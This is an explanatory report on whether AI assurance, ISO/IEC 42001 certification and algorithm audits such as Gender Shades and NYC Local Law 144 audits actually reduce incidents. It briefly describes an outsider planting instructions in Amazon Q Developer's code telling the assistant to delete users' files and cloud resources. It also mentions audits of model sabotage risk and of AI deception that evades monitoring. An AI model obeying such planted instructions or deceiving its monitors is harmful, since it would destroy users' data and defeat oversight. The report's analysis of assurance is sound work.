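# Outcome evidence for AI assurance and certification

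## What do AI assurance and certification promise, and what would count as proof?

AI assurance is any process that measures, evaluates and communicates whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated criteria. The idea comes from accounting, where an independent firm examines a company's books so that investors don't have to take the company's word for them. Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have their own versions, and there is now a market for AI assurance too. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in the British market and estimates that they contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024.

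The government's main argument for the industry is that more buyers will adopt AI systems if they can see that the systems are trustworthy, and that the economy will grow as a result. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published four years earlier by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government advisory body, distinguishes people's trust in a system from the system's actual trustworthiness. Good assurance brings the two into line. Assurance that raises only trust leaves people worse off than no assurance would, because they rely on systems that will fail them.

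To find out which of these has happened, somebody has to look at failures. In CDEI's description of the accounting model, an assurance engagement has five elements: three parties (the organisation responsible, the practitioner who examines it and the user who relies on the result), an agreed subject, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. None of these elements requires anyone to return later and count failures.

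### The basic terms

Testing means using a set procedure to determine a characteristic of something. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test companies' models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tests found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

In an audit, someone examines a system or organisation against criteria and reports a finding. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

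Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or management system meets a standard. A company can, for example, obtain a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier is competent to certify. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, has been running a pilot for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, with Schellman Compliance and TUV UK among the participants.

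A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write them. An AI developer might use one to argue that a chatbot cannot help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack, because expert testers failed to get such help from it and the version on sale is the one they tested. An auditor can then challenge either reason.

These meanings mostly follow ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the subject, but usage varies. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) uses "certification" only for the competence of individual professionals. In hospitals, "accreditation" means approval of the hospital itself. ISO/IEC defines a "third party" as anyone who is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user, whereas *Going pro?* also requires that the assessor have no contract with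 the client. A certifier whom the client pays would therefore be a third party under the ISO/IEC definition but not under the stricter one.

Schemes also differ in what the assessor examines. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. It covers how an organisation sets policy, manages risk and corrects faults, so certification applies to the organisation, not to any particular model. The British Standards Institution, by contrast, sells a service in which its staff assess the algorithms, models and datasets of a particular AI system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish "process audits" from "technology-oriented audits". They note that the researchers working on each have interacted little.

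### From documents to incidents

Documents describe practices, practices shape how the system behaves, and that behaviour affects whether incidents occur once people use the system. Each of these steps can fail. Most assurance evidence is about the documents and practices, although the public is mostly interested in whether incidents occur.

A company may have an excellent written policy on when to release a model and ignore it under deadline. An auditor who has a few weeks and works mainly from what the company hands over cannot see this. Even a company that follows sound practices may build an unsound system. Kim and colleagues propose that assessors score both the process behind an AI system and its "outcomes", but say they do not try to establish a causal relationship between the two. They assume that design and governance shape what a system later does, a premise that is plausible and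 widely accepted. Their "outcomes" are things like data, models and experimental results, rather than injuries or wrongful decisions.

A good test result misleads most easily at the step from behaviour to incidents. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a company's activity as if it were the whole. An auditor may test the flagship product and miss a riskier internal tool. A developer may swap a safety filter after the test, so the result no longer describes the system in use. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do damage inside an agent that chains many actions. A worrying test result can also mislead, since strong controls around a model with alarming abilities may keep its real failures rare.

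The same paper offers a scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for stating how far an audit has closed such gaps. The scale applies to audits of companies that build the most capable models.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor works from | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outside access to one system, plus company statements | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
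| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Internal records, staff interviews, partial access to model internals | Problems in unsampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, training data and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion |

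The AAL scale measures confidence in an auditor's conclusions, not how safe a company is. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a company audited at AAL-4 could still have many incidents. Nor could anyone yet compare harm across the scale, because in January 2026 the paper put AAL-1 at the peak of current practice and described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. Brundage and colleagues do argue that auditing would make AI safer, and their most concrete support is the faults that government testers caught before release. Those cases show that outside scrutiny can change a system, but they don't show how many incidents the faults would have caused.

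### Predicting failures and preventing them

Judging safety requires an incident rate, which is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount of use during which an incident could have happened. A company with ten failures may be safer than one with five if it runs a hundred times as many systems. Exposure might be measured in miles for a driverless car, decisions for a credit-scoring system, or system-years, where one system-year is one system in use for one year.

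People can make two different claims about how a certificate relates to incident rates. The first is that certified firms will have fewer failures than uncertified ones. If so, the certificate has predictive validity. The second is that going through certification causes firms to have fewer failures, and the size of that reduction is the treatment effect. An insurer setting premiums can rely on prediction alone, but a government considering compulsory certification needs to know the treatment effect.

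An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose 100 careful firms and 100 careless firms run ten AI systems each. In the first year, before any certificate exists, the careful firms have 30 incidents in 1,000 system-years and the careless firms have 50 in the same number. Then a certificate comes on the market. Only the careful firms apply, and all of them pass without changing how they work, since they already do what the standard requires. Meanwhile, a supplier to both groups ships a more reliable model, which prevents ten incidents in each group.

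| Incidents per 1,000 system-years | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that became certified | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Firms that stayed uncertified | 50 | 40 | −10 |

The certifier can now truthfully advertise that certified firms have half the incident rate of uncertified ones, and that its clients' incidents fell by a third after certification. The certificate has predictive validity here, and an insurer would do well to use it. But its treatment effect is zero. The gap between certified and uncertified firms is entirely a selection effect, because safer firms chose to apply. If a government forced the careless firms through the same process and they also carried on as before, it would prevent no incidents. Once every firm held the certificate, having one would no longer predict a lower incident rate.

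Difference-in-differences separates the two. The analyst subtracts the change in the uncertified group from the change in the certified group over the same period. Here that is −10 minus −10, which is zero, the right answer. If the certified firms had gone from 30 to 12 instead, the result would be −18 minus −10, or −8, and the analyst would credit certification with preventing eight incidents per 1,000 system-years. Comparing each group with its own past removes the advantage the careful firms already had, and subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of the better model that everybody received.

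A weakness of the method is that it assumes both groups' incident rates would have moved in parallel without the certificate, which nobody can observe. "In parallel" could also mean falling by the same number of incidents or by the same percentage. The uncertified firms' rate fell by ten incidents, or one fifth. An analyst who expected equal percentages would have predicted 24 incidents for the certified firms, seen 20, and concluded that certification prevented four. Several years of records from before the certificate would help to show which assumption fits. They would not help much if firms tend to apply during a clean-up prompted by a scandal, because their rates would then have dropped faster than other firms' anyway.

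A serious, publicized failure at one certified firm doesn't refute the claim that certification predicts fewer incidents or the claim that it reduces them, because both claims are about rates. For the same reason, one firm's clean record doesn't support either claim. In the example, the certificate predicts well, yet the 100 certified firms had 20 incidents. If incidents strike at random, about 18 of those firms had at least one. If certification had worked and cut the count to 12, about 11 firms would still have had a failure. About 67 of the 100 uncertified firms would have had a year without incidents. The number of firms a real study would need depends on how rare incidents are. A single failure does refute the idea that certified systems never fail, but ISO/IEC disclaim any such guarantee, stating that a statement of conformity provides no legal guarantee of itself. Financial auditors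 have long struggled with the same "expectations gap", in which the public takes a clean audit to mean that there is no fraud.

### How much proof the existing tools have

Developers and auditors already have many responsible-AI tools, such as checklists, software for measuring bias, templates for documenting datasets, and audit procedures. Kim and colleagues report that about two-thirds of these tools come with no empirical evidence, even suggestive evidence, of usability or effectiveness.

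The figure comes from a systematic review by some of the same researchers, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which began with 1,313 papers from two academic search engines and ended with 226 tools. Only 36.3% of the tools came with any sign that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective. A pilot in a real organisation counted as a check, but so did a test of the code or a hypothetical case study. A tool that met this standard does not necessarily work, and the other tools lacked even a hypothetical case study. The untested tools may still be useful, since experts built some of them in consultation with the people affected. Kuehnert and colleagues worry that organisations will use unvalidated tools badly and come away with a "false sense of assurance", which is the same concern as CDEI's about misplaced trust.

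An earlier and smaller study, *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024), examined what such checks consist of. It covered 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools. Berman and colleagues chose the tools for variety, so their counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Most evaluators in the sample ran small qualitative studies, such as interviews, workshops or think-aloud sessions, and most wanted to know whether people could use the tool. Berman and colleagues consider a tool effective only if using it causes the desired result. A usability study of a dataset template, for example, tests whether engineers can fill it in, whereas an effectiveness study would test whether using the template reduced misuse of the data. They point to education and medicine, where researchers randomise who receives an intervention or,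 when they cannot, use methods such as difference-in-differences.

In a first trial of the Carnegie Mellon framework, Kim and colleagues applied it to a document-tagging tool that a large private firm had already retired and to a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people who had worked on or with the two systems, then asked six outside experts for their opinion, and they describe the results as exploratory. They write that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years, in which assessors diagnose problems, help the organisation fix them and return to see whether the AI system has improved more than it would have under another approach. As they outline it, that study would measure the system's quality but would not count incidents.

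## Has ISO/IEC 42001 certification been tied to fewer AI incidents?

No published study appears to have tied ISO/IEC 42001 certification to either fewer or more AI incidents. Researchers have compared injuries at firms with and without OHSAS 18001, an older workplace safety standard, but nobody seems to have made the same comparison for AI. A certifier that knew of a favourable result would presumably advertise it. DNV, one of the world's largest certifiers, promises more trust, stronger governance and readiness for regulation on its sales page, *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. NSAI, Ireland's national certifier, also promises better risk management and a competitive edge. Neither gives a figure on incidents, and nor does Sigman (2025) in *ISO 42001*, an account of the standard by a manager at the American certifier Schellman.

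Companies have nonetheless sought certification since ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. By 2026, CEPA, a policy institute, had named AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders.

### What a company has to do

To earn a certificate, an organisation must build an AI management system, which consists of the policies, objectives and processes it uses to direct its work on AI. Clauses 4 to 10 of the standard set the requirements and follow the same outline as ISO's standards for quality and information security. The last column below applies these requirements to a fictional company that sells software for ranking job applicants.

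| Clause | What the organisation must do | The invented company |
|---|---|---|
| 4, context | Decide which activities the system covers | Includes the ranking tool, leaves out an internal chatbot |
| 5, leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Puts one director in charge of AI risk |
| 6, planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls, set objectives | Lists unfair rejection as a risk |
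| 7, support | Provide people, skills and records | Trains engineers to test for bias |
| 8, operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | Runs the bias test before each release |
| 9, performance evaluation | Monitor, audit internally, review as managers | Looks at complaint figures every quarter |
| 10, improvement | Correct breaches and deal with their causes | Finds out why a team skipped a test |

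The planning clause calls for both a risk assessment and an impact assessment. The risk assessment covers anything that could keep the organisation from meeting its AI objectives, such as a lawsuit that drives customers away. The impact assessment covers consequences for individuals, groups and society, such as a qualified applicant never getting an interview. ISMS-AC's *What is an AIMS?*, a guide from the Japanese certification scheme, lists the impact assessment as one of the features that distinguish this standard from other management system standards.

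The company then chooses specific safeguards, called controls. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, which cover policies, internal roles, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for users, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. A company doesn't have to adopt all 38. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and gives its reasons for leaving out the rest. Two certified companies may have adopted different controls, so anyone who wants to know what a certificate means needs to read this statement too.

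No clause sets a maximum failure rate, and the company picks its own measures and objectives. The invented company could meet a goal of answering every complaint within ten days while still rejecting large numbers of qualified applicants. An auditor could object if the risk assessment had ignored wrongful rejections, or if managers had seen bad figures and done nothing, but the standard has no limit on wrongful rejections for the auditor to apply. A single limit would be hard to set in a standard meant for every industry, since a failure rate that is tolerable in an advertising tool could be disastrous in a hospital.

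### What the auditor looks at

Certification has two stages, which Sigman describes from the certifier's side. In Stage 1, which usually takes a day or two, the auditor reads policies and other documents to see whether the management system is well designed and the company is ready for a full audit. In Stage 2, which takes about one to three weeks, the auditor interviews staff, watches processes and collects evidence that people use the controls. The company must address any nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement) before it gets the certificate.

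The certificate lasts three years. In each of the two years after the first audit, the auditor does a shorter surveillance audit focused on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. A full recertification audit follows. At the invented company, an auditor might pull the records of several releases and check that each contains a bias test. That could expose a team that skips tests, but it would not reveal a poor test unless the auditor knew enough to question it. Neither stage requires the auditor to run the tool on new applications and count its mistakes.

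ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard (ISO, 2025), sets rules for certifiers that are meant to ensure auditors know enough. Auditors need a university-level education or its equivalent, four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and some recent auditing experience. A certifier may not advise its clients on AI management or carry out their internal audits, since it would be checking its own work. Clients may ask to keep source code or raw data confidential, but the audit cannot go ahead if the certifier decides it needs them to audit properly.

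ISO/IEC 42006 also sets how long auditors must spend, using a table that appears in *JIS Q 42006*, JSA's draft Japanese edition. The time is based first on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, and a developer with 100 such people starts at 12 eight-hour auditor-days. The certifier then adds time for complexity. One worked method adds one to two days for each AI system beyond the fifth, and half a day to two days for each high-risk system. If the developer had seven systems, three of them high-risk, the first audit would take between 15.5 and 22 auditor-days, including report writing. Surveillance should take about a third of that each year, or five to seven days.

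According to the same document, the audit is meant to determine whether the management system is effective, whether the company has chosen the controls that its risk assessment calls for, and whether the company has achieved its objectives. Auditors therefore judge effectiveness largely against targets that the company set for itself.

Two of the rules do relate to incidents. The audit team must collectively be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system responsible. And where a company manages high-risk AI, the certifier must agree with it on extra surveillance, which can include indicators that would trigger an additional audit. An auditor who uses these powers well might prevent a second failure of the same kind. The certifier would also learn things about incidents that outsiders rarely do, but the rules don't require it to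 pool that information with other certifiers or calculate an incident rate.

### What the public can find out

No official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates existed until 2026. *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), from the international accreditation body Global ACI, announced the first ISO Survey to include the standard. The survey covers only certificates that were issued by accredited certifiers and valid on 31 December 2025. It found more than 3.28 million across all standards, about half of them for ISO 9001, the quality management standard. Companies that sell services related to ISO/IEC 42001 give estimates in the hundreds for that standard. ISMS.online put the number of certified organisations below 500 in early 2026, while NovelVista cites about 350 by the middle of the year. Neither figure is a proper count, so the difference between them is not evidence of a decline.

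A survey of valid certificates leaves out companies that applied and failed, and those that lost a certificate during the year. If a certifier turned away a third of its applicants, its certificate would be better evidence of good practice than if it turned away none. NSAI tells customers that it has clear rules for refusal, suspension and withdrawal, but doesn't report how often it uses them. DNV advertises 90,000 certificates across all the standards it works with, but gives no number for refusals or suspensions. Neither certifier reports how many incidents its clients had.

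Companies do publish good audit results. In November 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced that it had completed its first surveillance audit "with no findings", meaning the auditor found no breach of the standard in what it examined. The result doesn't measure how many AI incidents AWS had, and a company with findings would have had little reason to announce them.

### Which systems a certificate covers

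An incident should count against a certificate only if the certificate covered the system that failed. Certificates often cover only part of a company's AI. The certificate AWS announced in November 2024 covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. The certificate of Auditdata, a Danish company, covers its use of AI to support software development, consulting and internal work. A customer might easily mistake Auditdata's certificate for an endorsement of its products, even though it includes the statement, required by ISO/IEC 42006, that it does not authorise the labelling of products.

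An incident at Amazon in July 2025 shows why it is necessary to check which services a certificate covers. An outsider inserted instructions into the code of Amazon Q Developer, a programming assistant, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version to the public. It said in its security bulletin that a syntax error had stopped the instructions from running and that no customer's systems had changed. Amazon held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the time, but the four services it had announced as covered included Amazon Q Business and not Q Developer.

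The case is therefore not a failure of a certified system, but it shows that a customer who knows only that "AWS is certified" may be wrong about which product an auditor has examined. If the same thing had happened to Q Business, it would have been fair to ask whether the auditor had sampled the controls on code changes and whether the statement of applicability included them. The answers might have revealed a weakness in the audit, but they would not have shown whether certified services fail less often than others.

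### PwC's 50 percent

In the absence of a study, the most striking consultancy figure comes from PwC's simulation of hypothetical companies. *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI* (Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo, 2025) reports that robust responsible-AI programmes cut the frequency of harmful AI incidents in these companies by as much as half. PwC ran tens of thousands of scenarios through a system dynamics model, a set of equations for how quantities such as budgets, trust and revenue affect one another over time. One group of simulated companies spent just enough to comply with industry rules, while the other spent a further 10% of its AI budget on responsible AI. Neither group was defined by ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

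The model needed a starting rate of incidents, and the article explains how the team arrived at 2% a year:

1. About 78% of midsized and large enterprises use AI, which comes to roughly 1 million organisations.
2. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, received 233 incidents in 2024. Dividing 233 by 1 million gives about 0.02%.
3. The team assumed that only one in ten publicised incidents reaches the database, which raises the rate to 0.2%.
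4. It also assumed that unpublicised incidents are ten times as common as publicised ones, which raises it to 2%.

Only the first two steps contain data. The two factors of ten multiply the reported rate by a hundred, and the result is very sensitive to them. The rate would be about 0.2% if each factor were three and about 21% if each were thirty. There are good reasons to think that the database misses many incidents, so some upward correction is sensible, but the article doesn't establish how large it should be.

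A more basic problem with the reduction of "as much as" 50% is that it depends on an assumption about how well responsible-AI programmes work, which was one of the model's 22 input variables. For example, if the yearly chance of an incident is 2% and a programme is assumed to remove half of it, the chance falls to 1%, a 50% reduction. If the programme is assumed to remove a tenth, the chance falls only to 1.8%, and if it is assumed to remove nothing, the chance stays at 2%. PwC's model is far more elaborate, with spending levels and regulation also affecting the result, but running it thousands of times cannot show whether the value for effectiveness was right. To check that, the team would have needed incident records from real companies with and without such programmes.

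Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that little data exists on how often AI incidents occur, that some inputs were assumptions from PwC's own experts, and that the results "may be directional rather than exact". But even the direction depends on the assumption that the programmes work. The model may still help a company that already has an estimate of effectiveness work out what it would imply for revenue. However, it provides no independent evidence for the estimate, and PwC sells services in this area.

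### Infosys's 39 percent

For *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential*, the Indian technology firm Infosys surveyed 1,500 AI leaders. It reports that good practice leads to 39% lower incident costs and 18% less severe damage. Infosys also scored the companies against its own index of best practice, and 2% met the standard.

"Leads to" is too strong for a survey of this kind, because companies with good practices may also be richer or use AI for less dangerous work. The leaders are also only about 30 companies (2% of 1,500), so if the 39% compares them with everyone else, a few expensive incidents could change it considerably.

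The figure also refers to cost, which can fall while the number of incidents stays the same or rises. Imagine two companies that each have one incident costing $100,000 and nine costing $10,000. The first detects only the large incident, while the second has better monitoring and detects all ten. The second company's average cost per detected incident is $19,000, or 81% lower, although both had the same failures. Good practice may also limit the damage once something has gone wrong, which would be a real benefit. It is hard to tell these explanations apart using a survey that asks executives to recall their own incidents. Like PwC's figure, the Infosys figure is about responsible-AI practices in general, so it would not settle the question for ISO/IEC 42001 even if the effect were real.

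The two firms report very different incident rates. In the Infosys survey, 95% of companies had experienced at least one incident in the past two years. If each year carried the same, independent risk, that is about 78% a year, nearly forty times PwC's 2%. Much of the gap probably comes from how the firms defined an incident, since Infosys included regulatory noncompliance and privacy violations, while PwC used a database of events that harmed people, property or the environment.

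Whether the effect of ISO/IEC 42001 certification can be studied at present depends on how an incident is defined. Suppose there are 500 certified organisations, which is a generous estimate. At the rate of incidents reported to the database, they would have about one between them every nine years. At PwC's 2% they would have ten a year, or five if certification halved the rate. But when ten are expected, five or fewer would occur by chance about one year in fifteen, so a single year of data would not be convincing. At the Infosys rate, nearly 400 of the 500 would have an incident every year, which is enough to study if certified and uncertified companies noticed and reported their incidents equally well. The comparison would also have to adjust for exposure, because the certified group includes several of the world's largest AI suppliers and a plain count of incidents per company would probably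 make certification look harmful.

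## Do algorithm audits change how the audited systems behave?

At least one audit, Gender Shades, seems to have changed how the audited systems behave. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published it in February 2018, and researchers measured three commercial products before and after it. The products belong to an earlier generation of AI, but this is still the best-documented example of an audit followed by a second measurement. Nobody appears to have measured an AI system before and after ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

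### Gender Shades and the re-test

Buolamwini and Gebru examined software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) sold this software as a service to other developers. In some of the face collections researchers used at the time, fewer than a quarter of the faces were women's, and in some only about one in twenty had darker skin. Software tested on these collections could therefore fail badly on darker-skinned women with little effect on its overall score.

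The auditors therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of photographs of members of parliament in which 44.6% of the faces were women's and 46.4% had darker skin. They calculated separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The auditors sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them two months later, naming the companies.

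For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. All three companies named in the original audit had released new versions within seven months of it, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Overall error also fell, so the companies had not achieved this by doing worse on everyone else. The table gives the gap between each product's error rates for its worst and best groups, in percentage points.

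| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.37 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.50 |

Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men, so their gaps are also their error rates for darker-skinned women.

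The researchers measured these two companies only once, so the study is not a difference-in-differences. Some of the improvement might have come without any audit, as companies replaced old models with better ones, but it is hard to believe that all of it would have. The gap at the three named companies shrank by about 22 points on average. If Amazon's gap had shrunk by as much over the same period, it would have started at about 54 points. That would require an error rate of at least 54% for one group, while guessing "man" or "woman" at random would give an error rate of about 50%.

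IBM and Microsoft also referred to Gender Shades when they released their new versions, which is better evidence that the audit prompted the changes than the timing alone. The companies couldn't train their software on the benchmark photographs because they didn't have them, but the published audit described how to build a similar set, and IBM did so. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own set, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97% in an independent re-test. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Without the re-test, IBM's customers would have had only the lower figure.

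The re-test measured errors on a benchmark. Nobody counted how many people the products misclassified in ordinary use, or what happened to them as a result.

### Publicity, and what the companies left alone

Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several competitors at once put pressure on all of them, because if one company fixed its product, the others would look worse to reporters and customers. This explanation fits what happened, but the study cannot separate the effect of publicity from the effect of learning the results. Every company named in the audit had also received its results privately, and perhaps an engineer who learned of a 30-point gap would have fixed it anyway. Testing the effect of publicity would require some companies that received only a private report.

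Amazon is a rough second case. *Actionable Auditing* named it in January 2019, and Amazon later released a new version of its software. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested that version in October 2019 and found a gap of half a percentage point between its best and worst groups on the same kind of task. The figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 31.37 because the photographs were different, a set of 80 celebrities. The new photographs weren't easy for every product, since Clarifai, which no public audit had examined on this task, had a gap of 19.10 points. One small company is a weak comparison for Amazon and Microsoft, which have far more money to spend on fixes.

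The same test also supports the main objection to relying on publicity, which is that companies fix only what somebody has measured. Raji and colleagues also tested how well the three products estimated people's ages, counting an estimate as correct if it was within eight years.

| Company | Gap when guessing gender (points) | Gap when guessing age (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 |
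| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost closed the gap that auditors had publicised, but they had a very large gap in age estimation, which auditors had ignored. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may give companies a reason to work only on the audited task. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Nobody had measured the age gaps before 2018, so they may once have been even larger and shrunk along with the publicised ones. Age is also harder to estimate, and the researchers calculated each celebrity's true age from the date on the photograph, which could be years after it was taken.

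Companies can also respond to publicity by changing what they sell. In June 2020, during the racial justice protests in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft paused sales to the police. Civil rights groups and politicians had cited Gender Shades in letters to companies and regulators, so the audit probably contributed, though the protests were the more immediate cause. A re-test that measures only error rates would miss these changes, which may have mattered more than lower error rates to the people the police photographed.

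### A law that relies on publication

New York City tried to get a similar effect by law. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the official summary from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Employers must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

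The main number in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool advances 50 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 45/50, or 0.9. If the tool had advanced only 36 women, their ratio would have been 0.72. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

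Some tools score each candidate and leave the employer to decide whom to advance. The auditor of such a tool calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. Before enforcement began, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) objected in *Local Law 144* that this measure misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They worked at Holistic AI, a firm that later conducted many of the audits. If exactly half the men and half the women score above the median, both groups have a ratio of 1, even if the 20 highest scores all belong to men. An employer that interviews the top 20 would then interview no women.

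Local Law 144 sets no minimum for the ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 can keep using it under this law if it publishes the figure, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The drafters were counting on publication to lead job seekers to avoid employers with bad results and to lead employers to look for fairer tools.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, in autumn 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

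The survey found no audit for some 95% of employers, but it can't show how many of them broke the law. An employer needs an audit only if its tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if, for example, its output outweighs every other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, so two companies could use the same software and have different duties because one says that its recruiters give the score less weight. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, uses no such tool or decided that the law didn't apply. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

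One of the other companies told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen to comply with the law by not using them for jobs in New York City. The law therefore had an effect, but whether it helped applicants depends on whether the company's human recruiters were fairer than its software, and no one audits the recruiters.

Gender Shades chose which companies to audit and published all its results, whereas under Local Law 144 the employer sees the results first. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or about $550,000 over a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff in a much more expensive discrimination case. *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups,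 for unknown reasons. Of the 386 impact ratios that the researchers found in published audits, only nine were below 0.8. This pattern would appear if the tools were fair, but also if employers published only favorable results.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, report less favourable results from a larger collection. They spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits that employers and vendors had published by November 2024, and in 53% of them at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier count less sharply than it seems to, because one audit may report a dozen or more ratios, for each sex, each racial group and combinations of the two, and so can contain one low figure among many acceptable ones. The later collection also covered more employers and another year.

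Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. In the example above, the women's ratio was 0.9. Suppose another 50 applicants left the question blank and all were women. If the tool rejected all 50, it advanced 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the true ratio is 0.6. If it advanced all 50, the ratio is about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the published audits that gave the number of applicants with missing data. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which places all of these applicants in whichever group is under examination. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share was 28%.

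Some of the audits covered few or none of the employer's own decisions. An auditor may use test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and in one such audit a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores. An auditor may also pool the records of several employers.

### What the city enforced

In June 2025, the enforcing department's then commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert on AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said it had not received a significant number of complaints.

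A low number of complaints is reassuring only if people know how to make them. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline and that 75% of them never reached the department. The staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies with published audits and found at least 17 potential instances of non-compliance, where the department had found one.

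The 17 potential violations show that two public bodies can disagree widely about whether the same documents meet the law. They concern the audit and publication rules, so they don't show that 17 tools were biased. The sample also left out every company that had published nothing.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of published audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells the audits the law requires and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their figures agree with DLA Piper's.

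A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in January 2026 and has generally been much more aggressive about enforcement. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), a law firm's review from April, describes cases over delivery workers' pay and illegal fees at employment agencies, but none over bias audits. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. By November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to list their automated hiring tools. No penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have become public so far, though one may well follow.

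### Whether hiring became fairer

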